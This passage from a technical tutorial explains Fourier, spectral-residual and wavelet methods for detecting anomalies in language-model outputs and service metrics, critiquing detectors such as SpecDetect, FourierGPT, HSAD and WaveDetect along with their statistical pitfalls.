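If a model gets stuck on an eight-token phrase and its log-probabilities repeat exactly, a 256-token record has power only at frequencies 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2, so its normalised entropy is at most 2/7, or 0.29. Independent random values would give about 0.91. A single improbable token in an otherwise constant sequence raises the normalised entropy to 1, because a spike contributes equally to every frequency.

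Faults can raise or lower a feature, so the last step should detect changes in both directions. A simple anomaly score is the absolute difference between the feature and its mean in the reference set, divided by its standard deviation in that set. An operator can also combine several features into a vector and use the Mahalanobis distance.

*Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) puts spectral features into a prompt and asks a language model to find anomalies in a series. In its example of hourly data, the strongest frequency is 0.031 cycles per hour, or one cycle every 32.3 hours. The normalised entropy is 0.44, and low frequencies hold about 1,150 times as much energy as high ones. The three strongest frequencies are 0.031, 0.030 and 0.029, which look more like leakage from one oscillation than three separate cycles.

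The prompt also contains a warning against locating an anomaly from features of the whole series alone. The periodogram doesn't show when a change happened, and a fault affecting 20 tokens out of 2,000 may barely alter it. The prompt therefore includes features for shorter stretches too. The *short-time Fourier transform* produces such features by taking a DFT of successive short, overlapping stretches. Luo and colleagues tried it on log-probabilities, using 20-token stretches that started ten tokens apart.

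### Locating an anomaly with the spectral residual

The *spectral residual* method points to the unusual values themselves. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Series Anomaly Detection Service at Microsoft*, borrowed it from image processing, where it finds the parts of a picture that catch the eye. It works as follows:

1. Take the DFT and split each component into its amplitude, |Xₖ|, and its phase, φₖ, which records where in its cycle the oscillation starts.
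2. Take the logarithm of each amplitude, Lₖ, and compute its average over q neighbouring frequencies, L̄ₖ.
3. Subtract the average to get the spectral residual, Rₖ = Lₖ − L̄ₖ.
4. Apply the inverse DFT to exp(Rₖ + iφₖ), which turns the components back into a sequence. The size of each value in this sequence is its *saliency*, Sₙ.
5. Flag a point if (Sₙ − S̄ₙ)/S̄ₙ exceeds a threshold τ, where S̄ₙ is the average saliency of the preceding z points.

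The Microsoft paper writes the averaging filter in step 2 as a q × q grid, which would suit an image. *Scalable Temporal Anomaly Causality Discovery in Large Systems* (2024) uses a single row of q equal weights, the natural form for a sequence.

Steps 2 and 3 divide each amplitude by the geometric mean of its neighbourhood. A slow trend has large amplitudes across a broad range of low frequencies, and the division reduces these to about the level of the rest. A spike has equal amplitude at every frequency, with phases that line up at the spike's position. Once the amplitudes are similar, the rebuilt sequence is largest where the phases line up.

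The division reduces sharp peaks in the spectrum less than broad ones. If q is 3 and one component is 1,000 times as large as its neighbours, dividing by the average, which includes the peak itself, still leaves the peak at 100 times the usual level. A very regular daily cycle can therefore remain prominent in the saliency values.

In the Microsoft tests, q was 3, z was 21 and τ was 3, so a point triggered an alert only if its saliency was more than four times the local average. The method works best when the point of interest is in the middle of the data, but operators want to know about the newest point, which is at the end. Microsoft therefore extrapolated the recent slope to estimate the next value and appended five copies of it to the series.

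The method was compared with an older FFT detector, which looks for areas of strong high-frequency change and checks them with a statistical test. *Precision* is the share of flagged points that are anomalies, *recall* is the share of anomalies that are flagged, and the F₁ score is the harmonic mean of the two. The KPI data are performance records from internet companies, the Yahoo data mix real and simulated traffic, and the Microsoft data are daily business figures.

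| Data | Older FFT method, F₁ | Spectral residual, F₁ | Its precision | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPI | 0.538 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.697 |
| Yahoo | 0.291 | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.765 |
| Microsoft | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.878 | 0.334 |

The method also takes little compute, processing the 5.9 million KPI points in about 24 minutes of processor time. Training a neural network to detect anomalies from the saliency values, using artificial anomalies, raised the F₁ scores to 0.732, 0.655 and 0.537.

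To compute these scores, Ren and colleagues counted a whole run of anomalous points as detected if the detector flagged any point early enough in the run, but they counted each false alarm separately. This suits operators, who need only one alert per incident, but it raises both precision and recall. Even with this scoring, about six in ten flagged points in the Yahoo data were false alarms, and the detector missed two-thirds of the anomalies in the Microsoft data.

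The spectral residual needs no reference set because it compares each point with the recent past. For the KPI data, this window was 1,440 points, or one day of readings taken every minute. An operator could apply the method to a model's latency or refusal rate. But a fault that lasted longer than the window would become part of the baseline, and the method might flag the recovery instead.

### Total energy ignores order

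The simplest spectral feature is the *total energy*, the sum of the squared sizes of all the components. It depends only on the values in the sequence and not on their order. This follows from *Parseval's identity*:

Σₖ |Xₖ|² = N Σₙ xₙ².

To prove it, write |Xₖ|² as Xₖ times its complex conjugate and add up over all k from 0 to N − 1:

Σₖ |Xₖ|² = Σₘ Σₙ xₘ xₙ Σₖ e^(−2πik(m−n)/N).

If m = n, every term of the innermost sum is 1, so the sum is N. Otherwise, the sum is a geometric series with ratio r = e^(−2πi(m−n)/N). Since r ≠ 1 but rᴺ = 1, the sum (1 − rᴺ)/(1 − r) is zero. Only the terms with m = n remain, and they add up to N Σₙ xₙ².

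Once the mean is zero, Σₙ xₙ² is N times the variance. The total energy is therefore N² times the variance, and the sum of the periodogram is N times the variance.

The total does not measure how often a sequence changes sign. For example, two short sequences both have mean 0 and variance 1, but one alternates at every step and the other changes sign only once.

| Sequence | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | Sum |
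|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first sequence has all its power at frequency 1/2. The second has all its power at frequency 1/4, which the DFT splits between component 1 and its mirror image, component 3. Their spectral centroids differ, at 1/2 and 1/4, but their total energy is the same. A detector that uses only total energy measures variance, so it can't distinguish the two sequences.

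### Variance as a sign of machine writing

SpecDetect, Luo and colleagues' method for telling human from machine writing, scores a text by its total DFT energy. Its main test was *black-box*: the detector had no access to the model that wrote the text, and a different model, GPT-J, supplied the log-probabilities. The human texts were 150 BBC news articles, 150 stories and 150 Reddit explanations. Twelve language models each produced machine texts by continuing the first 30 tokens of every human text to its original length.

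SpecDetect had an average AUROC of 0.8875. Lastde, the best earlier method that needed only one pass over the text, reached 0.8776, and the average log-probability reached 0.7596. SpecDetect's results ranged from 0.777 for texts by Phi-4 to 0.983 for texts by Claude 3 Haiku. A slower version, which compares a text's energy with that of 100 alternatives sampled from GPT-J, raised the average to 0.926.

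Luo and colleagues argue that noise in the raw sequence obscures the difference in amplitude, and that the difference is easier to measure in the frequency domain. This cannot be true of total energy, because by Parseval's identity one can calculate the same total from the raw values.

SpecDetect's score doesn't match the variance exactly, because it adds up only the components from 0 to N/2. With an odd number of tokens, this sum is exactly half the total energy. With an even number, the component at frequency 1/2 has no mirror image, so it gets twice its usual weight. This matters for the four-value sequences above, which would score 16 and 8, but for 200 tokens it typically changes the score by about half a percent. For texts of equal length, the variance of the log-probabilities would therefore give almost the same ranking without a Fourier transform. SpecDetect's result still shows that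 the spread of the log-probabilities identifies machine writing better than their average does.

Features that do depend on order were less useful. Luo and colleagues plotted the spectral centroid and spectral entropy of human and machine texts and found that the distributions overlapped substantially. They suggest that random sampling lets a model alternate between expected and surprising words about as quickly as a person does, though over a narrower range.

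The overlap in entropy is hard to interpret because the paper's formula uses the raw power of each component instead of its share of the total. Entropy computed this way depends heavily on total energy, which separated the two kinds of text well, so the reported overlap may come from the normalised version.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages*, had already tested whether the shape of the spectrum alone is informative. Their method, FourierGPT, subtracts the mean from each text's sequence of negative log-probabilities and divides by the standard deviation before taking the DFT. All texts of the same length then have the same total energy, so the method can distinguish them only by how that energy is distributed across frequencies.

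They trained six kinds of classifier on the spectra of stories, news and answers to biomedical questions written by three GPT models. The best classifier for each combination of model and text type was right between 58% and 83% of the time, averaging about 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the best of six after seeing the results somewhat inflates these figures, but they suggest that order carries some information about a text's origin.

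Most of the difference was at low frequencies, where machine texts usually had more power than human ones. GPT-4's stories and news had less, so a fixed rule would fail on some models. Part of the signal may also come from phrasing, since the models often began their biomedical answers with "yes" or "no" and none of the 450 human answers did.

To strengthen weak cycles in FourierGPT, Xu and colleagues move values one at a time from the front of the sequence to the back, take a DFT after each move and average the spectra. This step appears to have no effect, because each move changes the phases of the components but not their sizes, which leaves the spectrum the same.

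Distinguishing human from machine text is a different task from detecting a malfunction. Every response from an airline's booking model is machine-written, whether right or wrong, so an AUROC of 0.8875 on that task is no evidence that the same score would separate correct responses from faulty ones. An operator would have to test that on known failures of the model.

### A Fourier transform across layers

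Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, applied the FFT to a model's activations to detect hallucinations. Their method, HSAD (Hidden Signal Analysis-based Detection), follows activations from layer to layer at the answer's last token.

The models tested with HSAD keep a running vector for each token and update it twice in each layer. An attention step first adds information from other tokens. A small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the updated vector and adds its output. HSAD records four vectors per layer: the attention output, the running vector after the attention step, the MLP output, and the running vector after the MLP step. A model with 32 layers therefore gives a sequence of 128 values for each dimension of the vectors.

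HSAD takes the FFT of each dimension's sequence, ignores the constant component, and keeps only the size of the strongest remaining one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this gives 4,096 numbers. A neural network then learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is a hallucination.

The network learns from labelled examples of both correct and hallucinated answers, so HSAD is not an anomaly detector in the sense used here. An operator would need a collection of known hallucinations, and the classifier might not recognise kinds of failure missing from that collection. An automatic measure scored each answer's similarity to a reference answer, and answers below a threshold counted as hallucinations, so some correct answers with unusual wording may be mislabelled.

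Li and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the AUROC of HSAD and of the best of ten other methods for each combination of dataset and model. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, SciQ contains science questions, and the other two datasets cover general knowledge.

| Dataset | Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, HSAD | Qwen, best other | Llama 3.1 8B, HSAD | Llama, best other |
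|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 0.921 | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.802 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 0.947 | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.771 |
| NQ Open | 3,610 | 0.883 | 0.657 | 0.807 | 0.627 |

HSAD was ahead in all eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. Its lead on TruthfulQA with Qwen is too small to mean much, since the test set had only about 245 questions. Most of the other methods, such as the model's average log-probability and the consistency of several answers to the same question, don't learn from labelled answers. So the table doesn't show how much of HSAD's advantage comes from the Fourier transform and how much from the labels.

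Li and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a method. They replaced the strongest Fourier component with the largest raw value in each dimension's sequence and left the rest unchanged. The Fourier version did significantly better. But a Fourier component combines all 128 values in a sequence, while the largest raw value is only one of them, so the gain may come from averaging. The standard deviation of each sequence would have been a better comparison, because it also combines all the values but ignores their order.

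Another experiment blocked dimensions with large Fourier components while the model wrote an answer. The model then failed questions it had answered correctly before, or switched from Chinese to English. This suggests that those dimensions matter for the model's output. Blocking dimensions with large activations might have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that frequency, rather than activation size, explains the result.

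HSAD may create a strong oscillation by the way it builds its sequences. The four kinds of value recur in a fixed order, so if their typical levels differ, the sequence has a period of four regardless of what the model is processing. Its DFT will then have peaks at frequencies 1/4 and 1/2.

The order of the values makes a peak at frequency 1/2 especially likely. In the Chinese version of the paper, the order within each layer is the running vector after the MLP, the MLP output, the running vector after attention, and the attention output, so values of the running vector alternate with the outputs added to it. Suppose that in one dimension of a 32-layer model the running value stays near 2 and the added outputs are close to 0. The sequence is then roughly 2, 0, 2, 0, and its component at frequency 1/2 has a size of 128. Random variation with a standard deviation of 1 would typically produce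 a largest component of about 25.

The component at frequency 1/2 is the sum of the running values over all layers. Let h be the running value at the end of a layer, m the MLP output, r the running value after attention, and a the attention output. The layer contributes h − m + r − a to the component. Since h = r + m, h − m equals r. Since r is the previous layer's running value plus a, r − a equals that previous value. If this component is the strongest, HSAD records the average level of the running vector, even though it discards the constant component to avoid measuring a level.

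If the added outputs are negligible and the running value keeps the same sign throughout, the component at 1/2 must be the strongest, because every running value adds to it in full, while at other frequencies above zero the values partly cancel. In real models the added outputs are not negligible in every dimension, so this is an argument about the construction, not a finding about HSAD's results.

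The argument could be tested by recording which frequency is strongest in each dimension, or by shuffling the layers while keeping each group of four values together and then retraining the classifier. This shuffling leaves the components at 1/4 and 1/2 unchanged but scrambles most of the others. If HSAD did equally well on shuffled layers, the order of the layers would not explain its success.

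## Where Fourier scores fail

A Fourier score is useful only if normal sequences have similar spectra. Stationarity provides this, because a stationary process has a fixed *power spectrum*,

S(f) = γ(0) + 2 Σₕ γ(h) cos(2πfh),

where h runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, γ(h) is the covariance between values h steps apart, and γ(0) is the variance. *White noise*, a sequence of uncorrelated values with constant variance, has a flat spectrum equal to its variance. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, the spectrum falls from three times the variance at the lowest frequencies to a third of it at the highest.

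Can, Mikosch and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Weak convergence of the function-indexed integrated periodogram for infinite variance processes*, write the periodogram in almost the same form:

Pₖ = c(0) + 2 Σₕ c(h) cos(2πkh/N).

Here h runs from 1 to N − 1, and c(h) is the sum of the products xₙxₙ₊ₕ divided by N. If the values have mean zero, each c(h) estimates γ(h), so the periodogram estimates the power spectrum. If the process changes partway through, there is no single γ(h) to estimate, so the formula averages over different kinds of behaviour and may not describe any of them.

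Text from language models may often violate the assumption of stationarity. In *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared successive stretches of 200 documents and classed 28% of the AI texts and 15% of the human ones as non-stationary. They urge caution, warning that an AI system did about 95% of the work on the paper. The true shares could well be higher, since a short text can contain too little data for a test to detect non-stationarity.

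### Lost timing and false cycles

Reversing a sequence turns each Xₖ into its complex conjugate times a number of magnitude 1, so every Pₖ stays the same. A refusal rate that jumps from 2% to 6% halfway through a record therefore has the same periodogram as one that drops from 6% to 2%. The periodogram discards the phases of the components, which contain the timing. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (VanderPlas, 2017) shows that delaying a signal also changes only the phase of its transform.

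The jump also looks like a slow cycle. Suppose the record covers 200 hours and the rate otherwise varies randomly by about one percentage point from hour to hour. The jump raises the power of component 1, which completes one cycle in 200 hours, to about 325 times its usual level. An operator who looked only at the strongest peak would conclude that refusals follow an eight-day cycle.

A gradual trend has a similar effect. If a sequence of N values rises in a straight line by R standard deviations of its noise, and the noise is white with variance 1, the trend adds about

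NR²/(4π²k²)

to Pₖ at low frequencies. About 61% of the trend's power is in component 1 and 83% is in the lowest three. Over 200 values, a total rise of one standard deviation is hard to see on a plot, but it adds about 5 to the lowest component, which would otherwise average 1. Scargle and Wagner (2026), in *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis*, warn astronomers about the same trap, because slow changes without any period often produce peaks in a periodogram.

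### Misleading frequencies

Leakage spreads power from a strong slow component into faster ones. VanderPlas explains that recording a signal for a limited time amounts to multiplying an endless signal by a window that equals 1 during the recording and 0 outside it. In the spectrum, this turns each sharp line into a peak with ripples on both sides, and the peak gets narrower as the recording gets longer. The ripples can hide a weaker oscillation. By the formula above, a trend of ten standard deviations over 200 values adds more power to each of the 22 lowest components than the noise does.

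The peaks are also wide enough that two cycles whose frequencies differ by less than about 1/N usually merge into one peak. Scargle and Wagner separated two simulated cycles only 0.3/N apart in frequency by fitting both at once, but the noise was a tenth of the weaker cycle's amplitude.

*Aliasing* makes a fast cycle look like a slow one. If an operator reads a service's latency once an hour, the highest frequency the readings can show is half a cycle per hour, the *Nyquist limit*. Suppose a maintenance job slows the service every 65 minutes. Each reading then falls five minutes earlier in the job's cycle than the last, so the readings repeat every 13 hours, and the operator cannot tell from them that the true period is 65 minutes.

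Averaging latency over each hour, instead of reading it once an hour, reduces aliasing. Averaging over the full step between readings multiplies a cycle's amplitude by sin(πf)/(πf), where f is the cycle's frequency in cycles per step (*Observational techniques to measure solar and stellar oscillations*, 2015). The 65-minute cycle has a frequency of 12/13 per hour, so hourly averaging cuts its amplitude to about 8% of its original value.

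The *Lomb–Scargle periodogram* fits a sine and a cosine at each frequency to a set of values, even if they were recorded at irregular intervals, so an operator could apply it to individual requests. Scargle and Wagner stress that it doesn't correct for uneven sampling, although users often assume it does. Irregular gaps can weaken aliasing but also create leakage that is hard to predict. *Observational techniques* adds that gaps make the power at different frequencies correlated and that the usual probability distribution for each frequency generally no longer applies.

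The structures in a text are not evenly spaced, even though token positions are by definition. Suppose a model writes a list whose items average eight tokens, with a standard deviation of one. After four items, the list has typically drifted two tokens, or a quarter of a cycle, from an even eight-token spacing, so it produces a broad bump around 1/8 cycles per token instead of a sharp peak. The frequency also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If another tokeniser splits the same items into an average of ten tokens each, the bump moves to 1/10.

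When the Fourier transform is taken across layers, a frequency of 1/2 means that activations alternate between neighbouring layers, and a low frequency means that they change gradually with depth. Each layer has its own learned weights, and the first and last layers have special roles, so the layers are not repeated samples of one process and there is little reason to expect stationarity. If activations grow steadily with depth, most of the power will be in component 1, which then measures that growth rather than oscillation. Layer sequences can still give useful features, as the hallucination detector HSAD shows, but calling those features frequencies doesn't explain what they measure.

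### Noise that length does not cure

The periodogram is a very noisy estimate even when the process is stationary. If the sequence is Gaussian white noise with variance σ², the real and imaginary parts of Xₖ/√N are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ²/2. Their squares add up to Pₖ, which therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean σ²:

P(Pₖ > tσ²) = e⁻ᵗ.

This holds at every frequency except 0 and 1/2. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so a typical error in Pₖ is as large as the quantity it estimates. A longer sequence doesn't reduce this error, because it adds frequencies rather than information about each one.

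Testing many frequencies makes false alarms more likely. At a single frequency, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 4.6 times the mean power. If an operator applies that threshold at 50 frequencies, as for a sequence of about 100 values, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To reduce this to 1%, the threshold has to be about 8.5 times the mean power.

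A longer sequence does make it easier to detect a real oscillation that lasts throughout. An oscillation of amplitude A adds NA²/4 to the power at its frequency. In 100 values of unit-variance noise, it needs an amplitude of about 0.55 to reach the stricter threshold on average. In 1,000 values, about 0.2 is enough, even though there are ten times as many frequencies to test.

The calculation also assumes that the noise is white. If successive values are correlated as in the example at the start of this section, the lowest frequencies have three times the average power, so a threshold for white noise flags them about 22% of the time instead of 1%. At the highest frequencies, the false-alarm rate is about one in a million, and the detector misses moderate faults. Dividing each Pₖ by its average at that frequency in the reference set corrects this. Scargle and Wagner consider this kind of mistake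 common and suggest that trusting only the peaks that are obvious to the eye may not be too extreme.

### One extreme value affects every frequency

A brief spike has a broad spectrum. In 100 values of white noise with variance 1, the expected value of |Xₖ|² is about 100 at every frequency. A single spike of height 20 adds 20² = 400 to each of these expected values. The average Pₖ rises from 1 to 5, and about half of the frequencies exceed the 1% threshold of 4.6. A monitor that tests frequencies separately would report faults across the whole spectrum, even though only one value was unusual.

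The spike can also hide a real oscillation. An oscillation with an amplitude of 0.8 would normally have about 17 times the power of neighbouring frequencies, but the spike reduces this to about four times. Dividing the spectrum by its total, as normalised features do, doesn't restore the contrast.

When the variance is infinite, such spikes dominate however long the sequence is. Can and colleagues note that autocovariance and the spectrum then "lose their meaning", because both depend on the variance. They study *stable* distributions, whose tails depend on a number α between 0 and 2 and whose variance is infinite whenever α is below 2. When α = 1, the distribution is Student's t with 1 degree of freedom. For independent values from that distribution, the sample variance c(0) grows roughly in proportion to N, so a sequence ten times as long typically has a periodogram about ten times as high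 at every frequency, although the process is the same.

Part of the theory still holds for *linear processes*, in which each value is a weighted sum of present and past random shocks. The weights determine how strongly the process amplifies each frequency, even if the shocks have infinite variance. Can and colleagues estimate this with the *self-normalised* periodogram, Pₖ/c(0). Dividing by c(0) turns the covariances in the formula into correlations, which converge as the sequence grows. For independent values with α = 1, the error in these correlations shrinks like (log N)/N, faster than the usual 1/√N.

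The errors of integrated periodograms, such as band power, follow ratios of stable variables rather than Gaussians, so Gaussian thresholds are wrong even after normalisation. When α is below 1, the error of the power in a band with sharp edges also has no limiting distribution at the rate that applies to smoother features. For band power on such data, weights that fall gradually at the edges of the band would work better.

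Normalisation may also work poorly when extreme values come in clusters, as slow requests do during an outage. *Moments for self-normalized partial sums* (2026) proves that a normalised sum can then have a limit with infinite moments, which cannot happen when the values are independent. The result covers only sums, which correspond to the Fourier component at frequency zero. Other frequencies may have the same problem, but the result does not prove it.

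Infinite variance is an idealisation, but it is relevant to the traffic a service handles. Can and colleagues cite studies that found it describes the sizes of web data transfers well.

### When machine text fluctuates more than human text

SpecDetect identifies machine writing by its low total energy, which by Parseval's identity measures the variance of the log-probabilities. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, explains why this variance differs between human and machine text and tests when the difference disappears.

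Their explanation divides the possible next tokens at each position into a *head*, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 90%, and a *tail* containing the rest. Let γ be the share of a text's tokens that come from the tail, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the log-probabilities in each group. The variance of the whole sequence is then

σ² = (1 − γ)σ²_head + γσ²_tail + γ(1 − γ)(μ_tail − μ_head)².

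The first two terms are the variation within each group. The third comes from switching between them.

For example, suppose head tokens have a mean log-probability of −1 and a variance of 1, while tail tokens have a mean of −6 and a variance of 4. If 15% of a person's tokens and 5% of a machine's come from the tail, the variances are about 4.6 for the person and 2.3 for the machine. Switching between head and tail tokens accounts for 2.0 of the difference between them, which is about 2.3, so a few improbable words produce most of the signal.

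Luo and colleagues found that the main assumption, that people use tail tokens more often than machines do, held on news, stories and Reddit answers, though the gap was smaller for news. The formula for the difference also assumes that the head and tail groups have the same means and variances in human and machine text. The model does not depend on token order, so it explains why variance works as a score but gives frequency no separate role.

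They tested the predictions on machine texts by Llama 2 13B, using much the same setup as the original SpecDetect experiments. SpecDetect was weak on texts cut to 30 words, and it gained more from longer texts than scores based on average probability did. This fits the model, because short texts contain few tail tokens. At a tail rate of 5%, a 40-token machine text contains two tail tokens on average, and about 13% of such texts contain none.

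Every score tested detected machine text less well as the model chose tokens more freely, but the fluctuation scores declined more slowly than the average log-probability. The tests varied three settings: *top-k* restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens, *top-p* restricts it to the smallest set with total probability p, and a higher *temperature* makes improbable tokens more likely. At temperatures above 1.2, machine text could fluctuate more than human text, which reversed SpecDetect's ranking. In the example above, this would happen if the machine's tail rate rose to 20%, giving a variance of 5.6.

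When an operator monitors a single model, a change in sampling temperature could trigger false alerts, so the monitor needs a reference set recorded with the same sampling settings as the model.

Differences in length are another source of error. Luo and colleagues say they use average energy to remove the effect of length, but their formula for it multiplies the variance by the number of tokens. A 400-token response would therefore score twice as high as a 200-token response with the same variance. The main tests avoided this problem by using texts of matched length. The tests on single sentences may not have, so some of their results could reflect sentence length. SpecDetect had an average AUROC of 0.841 for telling human sentences from GPT-3's within a document, compared with 0.909 for the average log-probability.

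Small edits were also hard to detect from the total. When GPT-4 polished individual words of a human text, SpecDetect ranked the edited version as more machine-like in only 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based on the average entropy of the model's predictions did so in 79%. When GPT-4 instead wrote the last two-thirds of the text, SpecDetect ranked 81% of pairs correctly and the entropy score 51%. A fault confined to a few tokens of a response would be similarly hard to detect from the total.

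### Repairing trends, noise and spikes

*Differencing* replaces each value with its change from the previous one. It turns a straight-line trend into a constant, which disappears when the operator subtracts the mean. It also multiplies the power at frequency f by 4 sin²(πf), so it suppresses slow cycles and amplifies fast noise. A daily cycle in hourly data keeps only about 7% of its power. A jump in level becomes a spike, whose power spreads over all frequencies. Subtracting a fitted straight line leaves most cycles intact, but it doesn't remove a jump or a curved trend.

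*Welch averaging* reduces noise by dividing the sequence into segments, which usually overlap, applying a window to each, and averaging their periodograms. With eight non-overlapping segments, the typical error falls from 100% of the mean to about 35%, and the 1% threshold for white noise falls from 4.6 times the mean to 2.0.

Averaging periodograms from shorter segments reduces frequency resolution. Dividing 1,024 values into eight segments of 128 widens the spacing between frequencies from 1/1,024 to 1/128. Cycles of 24 and 28 steps would then merge, and a 200-step cycle would not fit into a segment. Averaging also weakens the peak from a steady oscillation, because each segment contains fewer of its cycles. In unit-variance noise, the peak from an oscillation of amplitude 0.2 is about 11 times the background in the full periodogram but only 2.3 times in the average. Scargle and Wagner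 note that analysts routinely use such processing and must then account for how it alters the signal.

A 40-token reply is too short to divide into segments. An operator could instead average the periodograms of many replies, which reduces noise without losing frequency resolution. The average can show that the model's behaviour has changed overall, but it can't identify a single faulty reply.

*Clipping* reduces the influence of extreme values by replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the limit is three standard deviations of the ordinary noise, the spike of height 20 adds 9 to |Xₖ|² instead of 400. The limit has to come from clean data or a robust estimate, because the spike raises the standard deviation of its own sequence to about 2.2. Three times that is 6.7, and with that limit the spike would still add 45.

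Clipping can remove the signal the operator wants. Luo and colleagues replaced each log-probability with the logarithm of the token's rank among the alternatives, which changes how far improbable tokens stand out. Scores based on averages improved by 2 to 4 points, but SpecDetect's performance collapsed. The cause must be the changed spread of the values rather than the loss of fine rhythm, as they suggest, because SpecDetect measures total energy, which doesn't depend on rhythm. Clipping also flattens the peaks of a strong oscillation, which creates false power at three and five times its frequency.

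An operator can analyse the extremes separately by recording 1 whenever a value passes a high limit and 0 otherwise. *A Fourier analysis of extreme events* (2014) proves that the periodogram values of such a sequence become independent and exponentially distributed in long records, even if the original data have infinite variance. The sequence must still be stationary, with only weak dependence between distant values. This method would show whether very slow requests recur at regular intervals, but not how slow they are.

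### Keeping track of time

The short-time Fourier transform recovers the timing of a fault by computing a spectrum for each short window of tokens. If an oscillation lasts for only 20 of 200 tokens, its power relative to noise is about ten times as high in a window covering those tokens as in the periodogram of the whole response. The transform also distinguishes a sequence from its reversal, because reversing the sequence puts the same spectra in the opposite order.

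A 20-token window can't measure a cycle longer than 20 tokens, and its frequencies are 1/20 of a cycle per token apart. Windows also increase the number of tests. Ten separate windows with ten frequencies each give 100 tests, and at a 1% false-alarm rate per test, the probability of at least one false alarm in a normal response is about 63%. Combining the values into fewer features reduces this risk, but adding them all up discards the timing. In the original SpecDetect experiments, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the total short-time energy and the total energy of the whole text.

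A *wavelet* is a short oscillation that fades at both ends. The *continuous wavelet transform* stretches it to many lengths, slides each version along the sequence, and measures how well it matches at each position:

W(s, τ) = (1/√s) Σₜ xₜ ψ*((t − τ)/s).

Here ψ is the wavelet, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, τ is the position, and s is the *scale*, or degree of stretching. Short wavelets locate fast changes precisely, and long ones measure slow cycles. With Weng and colleagues' settings, the *Morlet* wavelet, an oscillation multiplied by a bell curve, contains about four visible cycles. It therefore covers about 32 tokens when it matches an eight-token cycle and about 320 tokens, more than many responses contain, when it matches an 80-token cycle.

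Weng and colleagues used wavelets to preserve the position of unusual passages, but their method then discards the positions by adding up the energy over all of them. This gives three features, one each for short, medium and long scales. By Parseval's identity, each feature is the square root of something close to a weighted sum of the periodogram, apart from effects at the ends of the text. The method had an AUROC of 0.855 on one benchmark of machine-written text, compared with 0.828 for the best alternative. The improvement can't have come from knowing where the unusual passages were. It may have come from combining three scales, or from the classifier, which learned from labelled examples.

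Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *WAVEDETECT* that a Fourier transform of a whole text loses brief local patterns because the statistics of language change with context. Their method keeps position information. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, assigns a probability to each token. A Morlet wavelet transform turns the sequence of probabilities into an image with position on one axis and scale on the other, and an image network uses it to classify the text as human or machine writing. They first train only the image network, then train the language model as well.

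One version was trained on about 6 million texts from the RAID benchmark, including texts altered to evade detection. Another was trained on a subset that excluded both altered texts and texts produced by random sampling. The table gives average AUROCs. Binoculars, which uses no Fourier or wavelet features, compares how predictable a text is to two language models.

| Detector | RAID | Successive versions of commercial models | Medical and legal texts |
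|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, full training data | 0.979 | 0.793 | 0.956 |
| WaveDetect, subset | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.826 |
| FourierGPT | 0.770 | 0.627 | 0.906 |
| Binoculars | 0.841 | 0.827 | 0.923 |

WaveDetect's performance depended more on its training data than on its wavelets. The versions trained on the full data and on a subset use the same transform, but only the full version clearly beat Binoculars on RAID. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of human texts, the full version caught 55% of machine texts on RAID, compared with 36% for Binoculars and 8% for the subset version. The full version did worse than Binoculars on the commercial models. FourierGPT, which applies one Fourier transform to the whole text, beat the subset version on medical and legal texts.

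Wavelets seem to perform only slightly better than a short-time Fourier transform. When Liu and colleagues replaced the wavelets with 256-token Fourier windows and trained on the same data, the AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.957 on RAID and from 0.795 to 0.790 on the commercial models. They don't report how the network would perform on the raw sequence of probabilities, so we don't know how much time–frequency analysis itself contributes.

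WaveDetect takes little compute to run, since it needs one pass through a small language model and an image network with 11.7 million parameters. Training took about five and a half hours on four GPUs. As with HSAD, an operator would find labelled examples of faults harder to get than the compute.

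## Scoring spectral features with the Mahalanobis distance

An operator can combine the two methods by using spectral features as the feature vector of a Mahalanobis detector:

1. Cut a trusted sequence into short, usually overlapping windows.
2. Subtract each window's mean, take its DFT and compute several spectral features.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix of these feature vectors.
4. Compute the same features for each new window and score it by its Mahalanobis distance.

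The windows show roughly when a fault happened, which a periodogram of the whole sequence does not. However, a window that overlaps the start of a fault can place the alert before the fault begins. *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to windows of rocket data, reduces this error by scoring each moment with windows that extend forwards and backwards from it, then keeping the lower score.

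### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Suppose an operator records a service's latency and computes two features per window, the log power of its slow fluctuations and that of its fast ones. Busy periods increase both, so the features have a correlation of 0.95. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, a busy window might lie at (1.5, 1.5), with a d² of 2.3. A window with strong slow fluctuations but weak fast ones, at (1.5, −1.5), has a d² of 90, far above the 99% threshold of 9.21. As with the long, fast response in the earlier example, checking each value separately would miss this window.

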